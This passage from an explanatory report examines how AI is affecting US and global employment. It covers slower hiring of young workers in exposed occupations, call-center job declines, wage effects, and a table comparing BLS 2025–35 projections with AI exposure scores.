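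These checks don't rule out a change that affected only certain jobs within a firm. For example, a company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped would produce much the same pattern. AI is also a more plausible cause of the later part of the payroll decline than of its beginning. The decline starts in late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT was new and few companies could have reorganized their work around it, while the CPS series diverge only in 2024.

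In the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mainly use AI to automate work from those where they mainly use it for assistance. Employment of young workers fell in the first group and grew in the jobs with the most assistance. This supports giving automated use more weight in Anthropic's scores. But if assistance goes with job growth, even half weight may be too much for a measure of displacement risk, because it raises the scores of jobs that AI may be helping.

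Some older workers may be affected too. In occupations with few college graduates, the payroll records show employment in more exposed and less exposed jobs diverging for workers up to age 40. Customer service and data entry usually don't require a degree, so experience may protect people in those jobs less than it protects software developers.

### Fewer new jobs, few layoffs

Employers describe the same slowdown in hiring. *Working with AI*, a November 2026 study for Anthropic by Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. It is unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot study of the same title. About two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

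Most of the companies that cut back were growing without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about a third of the reductions came from leaving positions empty after people resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after giving the checking to an AI agent. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves.

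Both examples involve work that scores high in the ranking, such as checking records and analyzing data. In the second, demand for analysts fell because people in another job were using AI.

Some of the losses would never appear in US employment records. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026) reports that nine of the companies had cut back on outsourcing, including software development, customer service and legal work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that offshore contractors were among the first affected. If a company in Ohio ends a contract with a call center in Manila, neither the CPS nor a US payroll company will record a lost job.

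The interviews are better evidence of how companies cut back than of how many do. Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory chose the companies to cover a range of industries, not to represent the economy, and all of them were Anthropic's customers. A manager also can't know exactly how many people the company would have hired without AI. One startup said it would have needed four times as many employees without AI, but it might not have been able to afford them, or might never have grown as large.

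*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar change at the company, with junior technical staff making up a smaller share of hires. By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy and less on technical knowledge. Few employers use AI nearly as heavily, so Anthropic's experience shows what could happen elsewhere rather than what is typical.

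National figures are consistent with slower hiring but don't show how much AI contributes to it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The two organizations attribute the gap to people not being hired rather than to layoffs, and consider AI a possible cause. The estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. It also covers all white-collar work, including managers and engineers, whose observed exposure is low.

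Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs found that advertised job openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI could substitute for workers, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. Openings fell more gradually in occupations where AI mainly assists people or has little use. The same division between automation and assistance appears in the payroll study.

### Customer service and call centers

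Customer service has the clearest decline among the large occupations at the top of the ranking. The Daily Herald reports that the number of US customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%.

The decline extends beyond the United States. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, estimates that the number of call center workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, only the eight most recent were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest.

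Revelio Labs also compares call centers with other office work in the same middle-income countries. Employment in the two grew together before ChatGPT, but since then it has stalled or declined in call centers while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general slowdown would have affected both, so the cause must be specific to call centers. AI chatbots are an obvious candidate, but companies could also be moving customers to ordinary self-service websites or cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

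Call centers have a strong financial incentive to use AI. A call costs $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with an AI agent, according to *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also mentions companies that dismissed call center staff and rehired them soon afterwards. Large operators are still planning for savings. TP, a global call center company, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions, according to Revelio Labs.

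In the Philippines, by contrast, call center employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, so the doubling is weak evidence about AI's effect. Call center employment could also be falling globally if work is moving from richer countries to the Philippines.

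AI may even be encouraging that move. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. If she is right, some American representatives may be losing work to people abroad who use AI, rather than to a chatbot. Their high score would still have pointed to a real risk, but they would be losing jobs for a different reason than the one the score is based on.

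### Pay

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in salary trends between more and less exposed occupations, or between age groups. They suggest wages may be slow to adjust because employers find it easier to stop hiring than to cut current employees' salaries. AI might also be raising pay for some workers and lowering it for others by similar amounts.

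Salary records can miss some losses in earnings. Average pay in exposed occupations doesn't fall when a graduate can't find a job, because the records cover only people who have one. It also doesn't fall when a former programmer takes a lower-paid job in an unexposed occupation. The March study's pay comparison doesn't show these losses either, since its data are from 2022.

Revelio Labs follows people after they leave an occupation. Among former call center workers in middle-income countries who moved to other work, only 10.8% took jobs in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Without figures for how leavers fared before chatbots, it is hard to say how much AI contributed to these outcomes.

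The company interviews suggest that workers receive little of the benefit of AI directly. Huxiu reports that among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Higher output could lead to higher pay later, especially for people whose skills are hard to replace.

### Official job projections

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their scores with the BLS projections for 2024 to 2034. For every additional ten points of observed exposure, projected growth over the decade is 0.6 percentage points lower. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' score of 74.5% would be projected to grow about 4.5 points less than one with a score of zero. Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship slight, and it weakens further when Yin and Ogut reweight the scores to match the workforce.

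The theoretical ratings alone have no such link with projected growth, which suggests that the usage data add useful information. But Massenkoff and McCrory also say that past government projections, though right about the general direction, were little better than extending existing trends. The link may therefore partly reflect the long decline of clerical work, which began well before LLMs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has since published a newer edition, *Employment Projections* (2026), which projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. The table gives its projections for the ten most exposed occupations and for those that Massenkoff and McCrory name as least exposed. BLS divides cooks into several categories, and the table shows the four largest.

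| Occupation | Observed exposure | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 110,800 | −7.3% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 2,666,000 | −5.3% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 131,800 | −25.5% |
| Medical records specialists | 66.7% | 200,700 | +7.8% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% | 952,700 | +7.0% |
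| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives | 62.8% | 1,279,400 | −0.9% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 57.2% | 377,200 | +7.2% |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 51.9% | 187,600 | +5.7% |
| Information security analysts | 48.6% | 192,900 | +21.0% |
| Computer user support specialists | 46.8% | 750,600 | −3.5% |
| Restaurant cooks | 0% | 1,417,500 | +12.1% |
| Fast food cooks | 0% | 640,500 | +0.6% |
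| Institution and cafeteria cooks | 0% | 454,000 | +2.8% |
| Short order cooks | 0% | 138,700 | −5.2% |
| Bartenders | 0% | 762,600 | +5.0% |
| Dishwashers | 0% | 480,400 | −1.0% |
| Lifeguards and similar workers | 0% | 162,000 | +5.5% |
| Dressing room and similar attendants | 0% | 16,000 | +6.4% |
| Motorcycle mechanics | 0% | 14,200 | +2.1% |

Together, the top ten occupations shrink by about 0.9%, while the zero-exposure jobs in the table grow by about 5.5%. Most of that difference comes from two large occupations. The top ten would grow by about 1.9% without customer service representatives, and the zero-exposure jobs would grow by about 2% without restaurant cooks.

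Rank and projection differ most for data entry keyers and medical records specialists, whose scores are less than half a point apart but whose projected growth differs by 33 points. An aging population needs more health care, which produces more records, so demand for specialists can grow even if AI lets each one process records faster. Similarly, BLS expects growing cyberattacks to increase demand for information security analysts by more than AI reduces it. At the other end of the ranking, short order cooks score zero, but their employment is projected to decline about as fast as that of customer service representatives.

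LLMs are only partly responsible for the fall in data entry jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists AI and machine learning among the causes, along with mobile data capture and optical character recognition, which turns images of text into text a computer can process and predates ChatGPT by decades. Data entry ranks fourth in the bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*. Its median wage is $41,340, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

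BLS projects 8,100 fewer programmers and 174,700 more software developers by 2035. It expects automation to make programmers more efficient, but it also expects people in other computer occupations to take over more of the programming. Much of the projected decline in programmers could therefore be a shift of work to those occupations rather than a fall in the number of people paid to write code.

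These projections can change considerably from one year to the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projected 15.8% growth over the decade for software developers and 28.5% for information security analysts. The new edition projects 10.2% and 21.0%. Both revisions are larger than the 4.5-point difference in growth that Massenkoff and McCrory's estimate implies between an occupation with the programmers' score and one with a score of zero.

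The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) paper *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency's projections assume technology will progress in line with past experience, and that staff adjust them only where there is convincing evidence of a change. If AI spreads faster than earlier technologies did, the projected declines will be too small. BLS expects the number of customer service representative jobs to fall by 141,800 over ten years, only slightly more than the 130,180 lost in the single year to May 2025.
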